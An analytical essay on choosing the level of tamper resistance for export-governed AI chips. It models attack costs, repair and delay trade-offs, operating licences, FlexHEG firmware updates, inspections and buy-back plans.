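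Sealing a chip also makes it hard to repair. Suppose 5% of chips fail each year and repairs would normally save half of them. Without repairs, the average chip delivers about 4.4 years of use over five years instead of 4.7, a loss worth about $1,500. If only 1% fail each year, the loss is about $300. Even at the lower rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have three or four failures in five years. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting spare chips inside large enclosures. They expect this to work better in Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where every chip connects through central switches, than in Google's grid layouts, where one failed chip complicates the routing.

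An enclosure that disables chips will sometimes do so by mistake. Anderson describes a trade-off between false alarms and missed alarms, and says temperature is the worst cause of trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and some security modules that his team bought on eBay arrived dead. If false alarms destroy one governed chip in a hundred over its life, they add as much as $250 to the cost of each chip. Reducing false alarms would require less sensitive sensors, which might lower k.

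The enclosure itself has no published price. Anderson's chapter mentions a $2,000 IBM security module and a $2 smartcard, which suggest a rough range. At $2,000, an enclosure would add 8% to the price of an AI chip, or 1% if eight chips shared it. An enclosure for AI chips would have to remove far more heat than a security module does.

One-off design work adds much less to the cost of each chip when many chips are made. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside development effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is $10 to $100 per chip over a million chips, but $1,000 to $10,000 per chip over 10,000.

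Excluding the enclosure, the low estimates for die area, encryption, repair and development add up to about $560 per chip, and the high ones to about $3,600. The high total includes encrypted links between chips but not encrypted memory traffic. Nobody can say how much an attacker would have to spend to break a chip protected at either price. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find the cost per device hard to estimate. If all three protection costs in the example were three times as high, the lowest level would be the best choice at $2,000 of harm, and the top level would be best only above $10,500.

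Delay can cost more than any of these items. Suppose the harm is $5,000 per chip, so that the total cost per chip is $1,100 at the top level and $1,400 at the middle one. If the stronger design takes a year longer and chips sold during that year have no protection, each of those chips costs $5,000 instead of $1,400. At a saving of $300 on each later chip, the stronger design would need twelve years of sales at the same rate to make up for the delay. It would be better to ship the middle level first and improve the next generation.

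### How fast does breaking a chip get cheaper?

The cost of breaking a chip usually falls after its release, because attackers' tools improve while the chip's hardware stays the same. Smartcards, the small security chips in bank cards and pay-TV cards, have the longest public record of this decline. In 2001, Anderson wrote that he knew of no technology that could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. By 2007, an attack could take a year and more than $1 million, with no certainty of success. In 2019, reconstructing a typical smartcard's circuits cost about $30,000 at the rates charged by reverse-engineering services in China. Anderson expected the cost of cloning a card to keep falling, perhaps to a few thousand dollars.

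A drop from $1 million to $30,000 in twelve years is about 25% a year. The comparison is rough because the 2007 figure is for a whole attack, while the 2019 figure covers only reconstructing the circuits. The cost of an attack had risen between 2001 and 2007 because the pay-TV and banking industries paid for better designs, but those designs didn't protect cards already in use.

AI chips may resist tampering better than smartcards. Anderson attributes part of the smartcards' decline to the size of their circuits, which mostly stayed at about 100 nanometres while makers of chip-testing equipment were aiming for 9 nanometres. Petrie notes that AI chips have features smaller than the common circuit-editing tools can resolve. Large chips also have more places to hide security circuits. Sony built access controls into the graphics chip of its PlayStation 2 console in 2000, and makers of unofficial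 accessories needed several years and millions of dollars to get past them.

Expensive security modules have a mixed record. Anderson's team attacked one IBM model, the 4758, from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware, but did get in through flaws in the banking software that ran on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes an expert who says that researchers have broken the security of every such module they could get hold of. That claim may be fair for complete products, but it is too strong for physical enclosures.

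A chip's tamper resistance can fall suddenly. In 1998 a newly published attack worked on every smartcard on the market, which held up the industry's development for a couple of years. In 2001 Anderson advised on the design of a chip with defences against all the attacks his team knew of. Around 2009 a colleague extracted its secret keys with equipment sold to hobby astronomers.

AI can now speed up the search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on 28 July, describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with one researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. The attack halved HAWK's effective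 key size. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though larger versions remain impractical to attack. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery did no damage. It would have been much worse if a chipmaker had built HAWK into a million governed chips. Doubling the key size restores the lost strength, but that requires new chips if the key size is fixed in hardware. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, greatly overestimated in 1977 how long one RSA key would last, but since about 2000 attacks on RSA have become cheaper much more slowly than Lenstra and Verheul projected. This slower progress is some evidence that old, heavily studied methods are safer for the parts of a chip that nobody can change.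 But a designer who also wants protection from quantum computers has to use some newer methods, which need a larger safety margin.

HAWK also suggests that the attacker's research bill could fall faster than the smartcard record implies. If AI cut a billion-dollar bill to $100 million, an attacker with 67,000 chips would pay about $1,500 per chip instead of $15,000. The cost of physically opening each chip would probably fall more slowly. Defenders can use the same AI tools before release, and a $100,000 review costs ten cents per chip when spread over a million chips. But they should not rely on that review alone, because attackers will have years of better models to use against a design that has already shipped. Anthropic warns against assuming that AI's abilities in this area will stay at their present level.

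The margin a chip needs depends on when R peaks. If k falls by a fraction d each year, it stays above R only if it starts at or above the maximum of R(t) / (1 − d)^t. The table lists the starting k needed for each price path.

| Price path | k never falls | k falls 10% a year | k falls 25% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level or falling | $15,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| Rises 40% a year | $34,000 | $47,000 | $86,000 |
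| Triples at the end of year one | $76,000 | $84,000 | $102,000 |

The path that rises 40% a year needs by far the largest proportional margin, because R peaks after attackers have had about three years to improve. If the cost of breaking a chip falls 25% a year, a chip that initially cost just over $34,000 to break would be worth breaking soon after its first year.

This changes which level is best. The totals here assume that protection costs follow straight lines through the three invented figures and continue at the same slope above $76,000. With $2,000 of harm and k falling 10% a year, the totals for the lowest, middle and top levels are about $1,150, $1,010 and $1,240, so the middle level is still best. If k falls 25% a year, they are about $1,170, $1,670 and $1,540, so the lowest level is best. At that rate, the top level becomes best above about $2,750 of harm, and the middle level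 is never best, because covering the path that rises 40% a year costs nearly as much as covering everything.

### One flaw can open every chip of a design

Pay-TV cards attracted much heavier attacks than bank cards because many of them shared a secret key. Anderson explains that someone who broke one bank card could rob one account, while someone who broke one pay-TV card could sell hundreds of thousands of copies. Governed chips resemble pay-TV cards because a flaw found in one chip can be exploited in every chip of that design. If finding a flaw costs $1 million and using it costs almost nothing, k is $10 for an attacker with 100,000 chips, even if the enclosures were designed for a k of $76,000.

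More of the same protection does not help against such a flaw. Let q be the chance that attackers find one during the chip's life. The total is then

T(k) = C(k) + H × [q + (1 − q) × P(k)]

With q at 30%, moving from the middle level to the top one still costs $700, but it prevents a break only in the 70% of cases where the design has no cheap flaw. The harm needed to justify the top level therefore rises from $3,500 to $5,000.

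Money spent on varied security designs may add more protection. Petrie recommends putting several designs of security block on each chip, with different cryptographic algorithms and ideally some that use no cryptography. Suppose a chip has three designs, each with an independent 20% chance of a fatal flaw. If an attacker must defeat all three, the chance of a cheap break falls from 20% to 0.8%. If defeating any two is enough, the chance is about 10%. These figures depend on the designs being independent, but they might share design software, a factory or a communication circuit, and a backdoor inserted during manufacture could affect all of them.

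Putting several designs on every chip makes a break less likely. Using different designs in different batches, as in the earlier example, instead limits how many chips one break can reach, which matters most if harm grows faster than the number of broken chips. Both approaches cost more to design and test, so they suit products with large sales.

### Three rules for choosing the level

The simplest rule is to match today's cheapest route by setting k just above the R implied by current prices. In the example, this costs $150 per chip, and the protection fails half the time. Black-market prices in China have moved more sharply than in the example, raising the R of the hypothetical governed B300 about twentyfold in five months. The rule is defensible if the harm is small, if a stronger generation will soon replace the chip, or if there is good evidence that alternatives are getting cheaper.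 It also makes sense for a first version that would otherwise ship with no protection.

Matching the expected route is usually the worst choice. The probability-weighted average of the three peaks is $32,900. A chip with that cost-to-break would need about $385 of protection, yet it would fail in both paths where prices rise. Its total would be $1,385, more than any of the three levels in the first table. Spending another $15 on protection would bring it to the middle level and cut the total to $800. An average works better when attackers' costs vary so much that a small shortfall lets only a few of them in, or when all plausible forecasts are close together.

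A designer who plans for scenarios where the attacker's alternatives are scarce and expensive accepts a high protection cost to avoid breaks in those scenarios. This is the right choice if the harm is large, if one attacker could collect many chips, or if most of the harm would occur in the years when alternatives are scarce. It also suits a government that plans to close a smuggling or rental route, because it should expect the closure to make alternatives more expensive.

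The case against overbuilding is strongest when domestic supply is about to undercut the governed chip. If the alternative's price falls 30% a year, R reaches zero after about sixteen months, and most of the extra protection guards compute that attackers could get more cheaply elsewhere. If the designer gives the three price paths probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and the harm is $2,000, the totals for the three protection levels, from lowest to highest, are $350, $440 and $1,100, so the lowest level is the best choice. Over a million chips, the top level would cost $950 million more to build than the lowest.

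Overbuilding could also help the domestic competitors. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival country's own innovation, while overly lenient ones let evasion continue. The model does not directly cover tamper resistance, but a more expensive and less convenient governed chip could similarly push buyers toward the domestic competitors.

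These arguments are stronger against the top level than against the middle one. If the harm were $20,000 per chip, the same optimistic probabilities would give totals of $2,150, $800 and $1,100. Even a designer who was 90% sure of cheap domestic supply should then choose the middle level. That confidence would need good evidence, since forecasts of Huawei's output have been wrong by factors of two to five. Cheap domestic chips also protect a governed chip only from attackers who can buy enough of them.

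A designer can choose a different level of tamper resistance for each component. If Petrie's area estimate is roughly right, the security blocks in several designs add little to the cost of each chip. Since they also can't be added later, they should be built for the scenarios in which the attacker's alternatives are expensive. Enclosures cost more in cooling and repairs, but Petrie and Aarne think some could be fitted to existing hardware. A designer could therefore reserve enclosures for chips going to places where an attacker is likely to get hold of them, although a retrofitted enclosure may be easier to separate from the chip.

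## What can still be changed after the chips are deployed?

In the example where the attacker's alternative triples in price after a year, the middle level of protection fails because breaking a chip costs only about $34,000, while the required resistance, R, has risen to $76,000. By then it is too late to change the silicon, but four other things can still change.

| Tool | What it changes | When it fails |
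|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Repairs some flaws, which raises the cost-to-break | The flaw is in the silicon, or the chip no longer accepts updates |
| Shorter licences, smaller allowances | Reduce the compute that one diverted chip or forged licence yields | The attacker has disabled the licence check |
| Inspections and seals | Raise the chance of discovery | The attacker does not fear discovery or keeps inspectors out |
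| Buy-back or early retirement | Leaves fewer chips to break | The attacker already holds the chips or outbids the buyer |

None of these adds a new barrier to the chip. Technicians might fit an enclosure around some existing hardware, but only if the owner hands over each server.

### How an operating licence runs out

The operating licence, a chip's time-limited permission to run, is the quickest of these controls to adjust. In Petrie's embedded off-switch, proposed in September 2025, each security block uses up its allowance as it works, and only a newly signed licence can raise it again. Every block needs a signature on its own random number, so a chip with a thousand blocks sends out about 16 kilobytes of numbers at each renewal. The owner can send these over a network or satellite link, or carry them by hand on a storage device. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing a simple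 but essential job, such as steering data left or right, and the chip's results become useless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also allows for licences whose expiry only slows the chip down, as in the RAND scheme.

An authoriser can tighten control by refusing a renewal or by granting less. Petrie does not specify whether the licence or the circuit sets the size of the increase. If the circuit sets it, each increase should be small, so that the authoriser can grant several increases at once when it wants a longer licence.

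The allowance is measured in operations, not days, so an owner could leave a chip idle and save its allowance for later. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for such counters and suggest requiring usage reports.

Shorter licences help most when someone diverts a chip without unlocking it. After the price triples, a chip-year of ungoverned compute costs $24,000. A diverted chip with a full 90-day allowance gives its new holder about $5,900 of compute, and one with a seven-day allowance gives about $460. A permanently unlocked chip with four years left yields $96,000 of compute, however short its licences were.

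Shorter licences also help against an attack that the holder has to repeat at every renewal. Suppose making all of a chip's blocks accept a forged licence takes $200 of work. Over four years, the attack would cost $3,200 with quarterly licences, about $42,000 with weekly ones and $292,000 with daily ones. Only daily licences would raise the cost above R, which is $76,000. If the attacker automates the work and cuts its cost to $20 per renewal, the total would be below R even with daily licences, at about $29,000.

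Frequent renewal burdens everyone else. A million chips with 1,000 blocks each, renewing weekly, need about 1,700 signatures a second. Renewing twice a day, the rate Petrie uses in one calculation, requires 23,000. Frequent renewal also makes outages more harmful. If the authoriser's network fails for three days, 100,000 chips on daily licences lose at least two days of work, worth about $4.4 million at the original $8,000 per chip-year. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication.

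### How FlexHEG updates its rules

A licence determines whether a chip may run. FlexHEG, the design with an auditable processor inside a sealed enclosure, also lets outsiders change what the chip may do. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, someone publishes new firmware with the revised rules, and the stakeholders who approve it sign it. The guarantee processor checks the signatures against its stored list of n authorised signers and installs the firmware only if at least k different signers on the list have approved. Different changes can require different numbers of signers, and an update can change the list or the number required.

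An owner could avoid new rules by not installing the firmware update that contains them, so each operating licence also states the oldest firmware version it works with. A chip with older firmware stops when its current licence ends. If licences last three months, an owner can ignore an update for up to three months.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version for treaties. The approvers are a few major states or blocs, and all of them must sign any change to the rules. Each update expires after a limited time, for example three months, and the first ones might last only one month because early firmware is likely to have bugs. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller group, such as a majority, can extend the current rules.

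### What engineers have built so far

Some of the technology for this already exists. Nvidia's H100 accepts only signed firmware and can prove its identity to a remote server. Intel sells Intel On Demand, which unlocks chip features by licence, and Ansari reports that RAND researchers compared their offline licensing scheme to it. Location checks are also fairly close to ready. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a rudimentary version has worked on H100s, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips.

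The off-switch and FlexHEG remain proposals. Ansari judges that physical inspection can be deployed now, but that hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and enclosures to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that they could be deployed in one to three years.

Tamper resistance that can withstand a state attacker is further off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, calls it an active area of research and still gives CNAS's January 2024 estimate of 18 months to 4 years.

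### Finding broken chips and removing them

Auditors can inspect chips without visiting the site. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests. An auditor picks serial numbers, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. If 5% of a large fleet is missing, 60 requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Sixty is slightly more than the number of chips that a fleet of 10,000 would need to replace each year anyway, which is about 45 at the failure rate they cite.

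The same request could reveal tampering. Staff could power up the returned chip without a licence, and if it still computes, someone has defeated the check. They would also have to confirm that it is the chip they asked for, since Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner might move a label from one chip to another or send a replica.

Seals are a cheaper but weaker check. A seal shows that somebody opened a server only if an inspector checks it and the attacker could not copy it. Petrie and Aarne note that some seals used in nuclear treaties have reportedly been compromised. They also want strict maintenance rules, because an attacker could use a repair as an excuse to open the enclosure.

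Discovery deters an attacker only to the extent that a penalty follows. With a penalty of $100,000 per chip, inspectors would need a 42% chance of catching each chip to make up the middle-level chip's $42,000 shortfall. A 10% chance would make up only $10,000.

Inspectors can use location checks to decide where to look. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware work would cost under $1 million and the network of servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or at most $12.50 a chip across a million chips. Ansari, citing the same underlying study, gives less than $1 million over several years for setup and maintenance. By either estimate, the cost per chip is tiny beside the chip's price. However, the checks cannot locate a chip stored in a warehouse, because a chip has to be running and connected to reply.

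Buying chips back instead makes it harder for the attacker to recover the cost of its research. Petrie's billion-dollar project needs about 13,000 chips to break even when R is $76,000. If the attacker can obtain 20,000 chips, a government that buys back 7,000 makes the project unprofitable. At $20,000 each, the value of a chip after one year, that would cost $140 million. The government has to act before the attacker does, because an attacker who expects to save $76,000 on each chip can easily offer more.

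An early-retirement scheme should also collect a chip before cancelling its licence. If the authoriser cancels the licence first, the chip is worth nothing to a lawful owner, and R rises from $76,000 to $96,000.

### Does it pay to wait for attacks?

If some protection can be added after deployment, a designer might reasonably leave part of it out at first and see what attackers do. Böhme and Moore (2010) studied this choice in *The Iterated Weakest Link*. In their model, a defender can block each possible attack by paying for the matching defence. The attacker knows what every attack costs and uses the cheapest one still open, but only if it is profitable. The defender can only estimate those costs, so the cheapest attack may not be the one the defender expected.

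Their worked case has 25 possible attacks on an asset worth $1 million. The cheapest has an expected cost of $15,000, each one after that costs $1,000 more, and a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. With no uncertainty, the best plan is to block the 11 attacks that cost up to $25,000. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the rest are not worth mounting.

The table compares a defender who must buy everything at the start with one who can add defences in later rounds. The return is the gain from security spending as a percentage of that spending.

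| Uncertainty | Defences bought, one chance only | Return | Defences bought at first, more allowed later | Return | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 51.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 52.8% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | – | 7 | 35.2% | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | – | 3 | 18.9% | 32.7% |

A defender who can respond later does better by starting with fewer defences, allowing some attacks, and using them to decide where to spend. If the defender has only one chance to buy defences, it buys slightly more when uncertainty is mild but none when uncertainty is high, because any particular defence will probably be in the wrong place.

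The result carries over well to firmware. Suppose a defence costs $50 per chip to develop in advance, there is a one-in-five chance that attackers will make it necessary, and each broken chip does $2,000 of harm. If engineers can instead write a patch for $5 per chip after attackers have unlocked 5% of the fleet, waiting costs an expected $21 per chip, less than half the cost of developing the defence in advance.

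A glitch detector has to be built into the silicon, so the same delay leaves the whole fleet exposed. Waiting then costs an expected $400 per chip, so the $50 is worth spending unless attackers would reach fewer than one chip in eight. The physical part of a governed chip belongs in the "one chance only" columns because the next chance to change it is a new chip generation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a redesigned generation would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old one in frontier AI development.

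Two other assumptions fit governed chips poorly. In the worked case, the defender loses 2.5% of the asset in each attack, but one shared flaw could compromise every chip of a design. The second assumption is that the defender learns which attack succeeded, but the owner of a private data centre can disable a licence check without anyone noticing.

Böhme and Moore's advice to buy no protection when uncertainty is high should not carry over to governed chips either. Their model counts only the defender's own losses, but most of the harm here would fall on others, and they say public policy may need to correct for such harm. The model also assumes that an attacker needs only one open route to succeed. That doesn't hold for physical attacks on Petrie's blocks, because the attacker has to defeat most of them on each chip, though a stolen signing key would still open everything at once.

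Designers can reduce the uncertainty before their only chance to act has passed. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the model to the period before release, and treats secure engineering as spending that helps the defender learn about a system's flaws and raises the attacker's costs. For a chip, that means paying outside teams to attack prototypes. Böhme and Moore also find that large up-front costs favour more early protection when uncertainty is moderate, and few products have larger up-front costs than a new chip.

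### A response plan

The licence issuer should decide in advance which events call for which action, because arguing about it afterwards uses up the time in which the action would help. The table gives a possible plan. Its delays assume that 90-day licences are in force, that a decision takes a month and that writing a patch takes another month.

| Trigger | Action | Delay before it takes full effect |
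|---|---|---|
| A rule closes overseas rental | Cut licences to seven days and make more return requests | Up to 4 months for licences, about 1 month for requests |
| A crackdown sharply raises smuggled prices | Do the same, starting with chips in countries that smugglers use | Same |
| Researchers find a firmware flaw | Issue a patch and refuse licences to older versions | Up to 5 months |
| Researchers find a flaw in the silicon | Stop sales, inspect, and buy back exposed chips | Months, and 1–4 years for a new design |
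| An owner fails a return request | Inspect the site and withhold that owner's licences | Days for the inspection, up to 3 months for the licences |
| Domestic chips stay cheap for six months | Lengthen licences and inspect less | About 7 months |

The longest part of most delays is the wait for existing licences to expire. Suppose governed chips with 90-day operating licences had been in service when the US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, and the authoriser had taken a month to react. The last of the old licences would have expired in mid-March, a month after the February deadline for existing data centres. With 30-day licences, the last would have expired by mid-January, a month before the deadline.

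A government that plans to close a route can avoid the delay by shortening licences first. But it gets no warning of a memory shortage or a change in Chinese customs policy, so licences should be fairly short even in quiet periods, perhaps a month, with the option of shortening them to a week.

An authoriser should be slower to relax controls than to tighten them. If it grants one-year licences because domestic chips look cheap, it cannot take them back if the price jumps the following week. A diverted chip could then run for the rest of the year, yielding up to $24,000 of compute at the tripled price, compared with $460 under a one-week licence. Waiting six months before relaxing controls would inconvenience lawful owners, but that is a much smaller loss.

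Ending the controls completely takes a deliberate step, because Petrie's chips stop working unless they are licensed. One very large licence would not be enough, since the allowance returns to zero whenever the power goes off. The authoriser would have to keep a server signing every request, or publish the private key for a batch of chips. Publishing the key permanently frees every chip that uses it, so it suits batches near the end of their lives. In FlexHEG, the approvers could sign an update that removes the rule.

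The plan cannot secure a chip if an attacker can remove its licence check for $34,000. The first two rows help with such a chip only through the return requests.

### Objections from owners and governments

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes Nvidia as wanting "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The fund, which supports the bill, replies that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. However, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the bill would have the government assess stronger mechanisms, including reduced performance and a kill switch. A buyer could fairly conclude that the terms may tighten later. The bill would support the plan's inspections and location checks, but the shorter licences would need another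 legal basis.

Distrust also affects R directly. If the prospect of tighter terms lowers a governed chip's resale value by $2,000, the chip needs $2,000 more protection.

Foreign governments have a stronger version of this complaint. Ansari argues that the power to disable chips remotely would concentrate leverage in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, and that many importers would find this unacceptable. This power would go further than that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect a member's reactors but cannot switch them off.

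Shared authorisation is the usual response, but it creates other problems. If every approver must sign a new rule, no state can impose one on the others, but the approver most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules can be. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a worse case, in which an approver secretly breaks the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's. Letting a majority extend the current rules prevents this, although with only three approvers, two could still coerce the third. If a single approver could extend them, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while keeping the old ones running in a hidden data centre.

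The signing keys are a target for sabotage as well as theft, since destroying every copy would permanently disable the whole fleet. Petrie suggests backups in several places and a quorum of independent key holders. Suppose there are five holders, each with an independent 5% chance of having its key stolen. If any one key is enough to sign, the chance that thieves could sign is 23%. If signing takes three keys, the chance is about 0.1%. If each key also has an independent 5% chance of being destroyed, requiring all five would create a 23% chance of disabling every chip, while requiring three would reduce it to about 0.1%. Holders who use the same software or supplier are not independent, so the real benefit would be smaller.

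Another reply is to set limits before the chips are sold. A chip could revert to a permanent baseline when its rules expire, so that it can always run small computations. *International Security Applications* compares this to a bill of rights, but says it would be very hard to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that nobody could patch a flaw in the baseline without the user's cooperation. A ratchet, under which rules can only become looser, would fully reassure owners but rule out every tightening step in the response plan.

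David Dalrymple's original idea for FlexHEG went further, with rules that restrict all future rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that key parts of that vision are probably infeasible for the first versions, both technically and politically. A more modest limit may be achievable sooner, with the circuit rejecting any licence shorter than seven days. This would protect owners from sudden harassment and delay an emergency response by a week at most. An authoriser could still withhold licences altogether, so owners would also need a contract or treaty that lists the permitted reasons for doing so.

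Inspections require access to the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site visits as invasive, return requests as relatively invasive and location checks as not invasive, so an authoriser can begin with location checks and send people only when something looks wrong. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would also allow periodic certifications from American companies that keep secure control of their own chips. Owners elsewhere may refuse access, and the authoriser can then decline to renew their licences. That threat doesn't work on an attacker who has already disabled the licence check, because their chips no longer need a licence.
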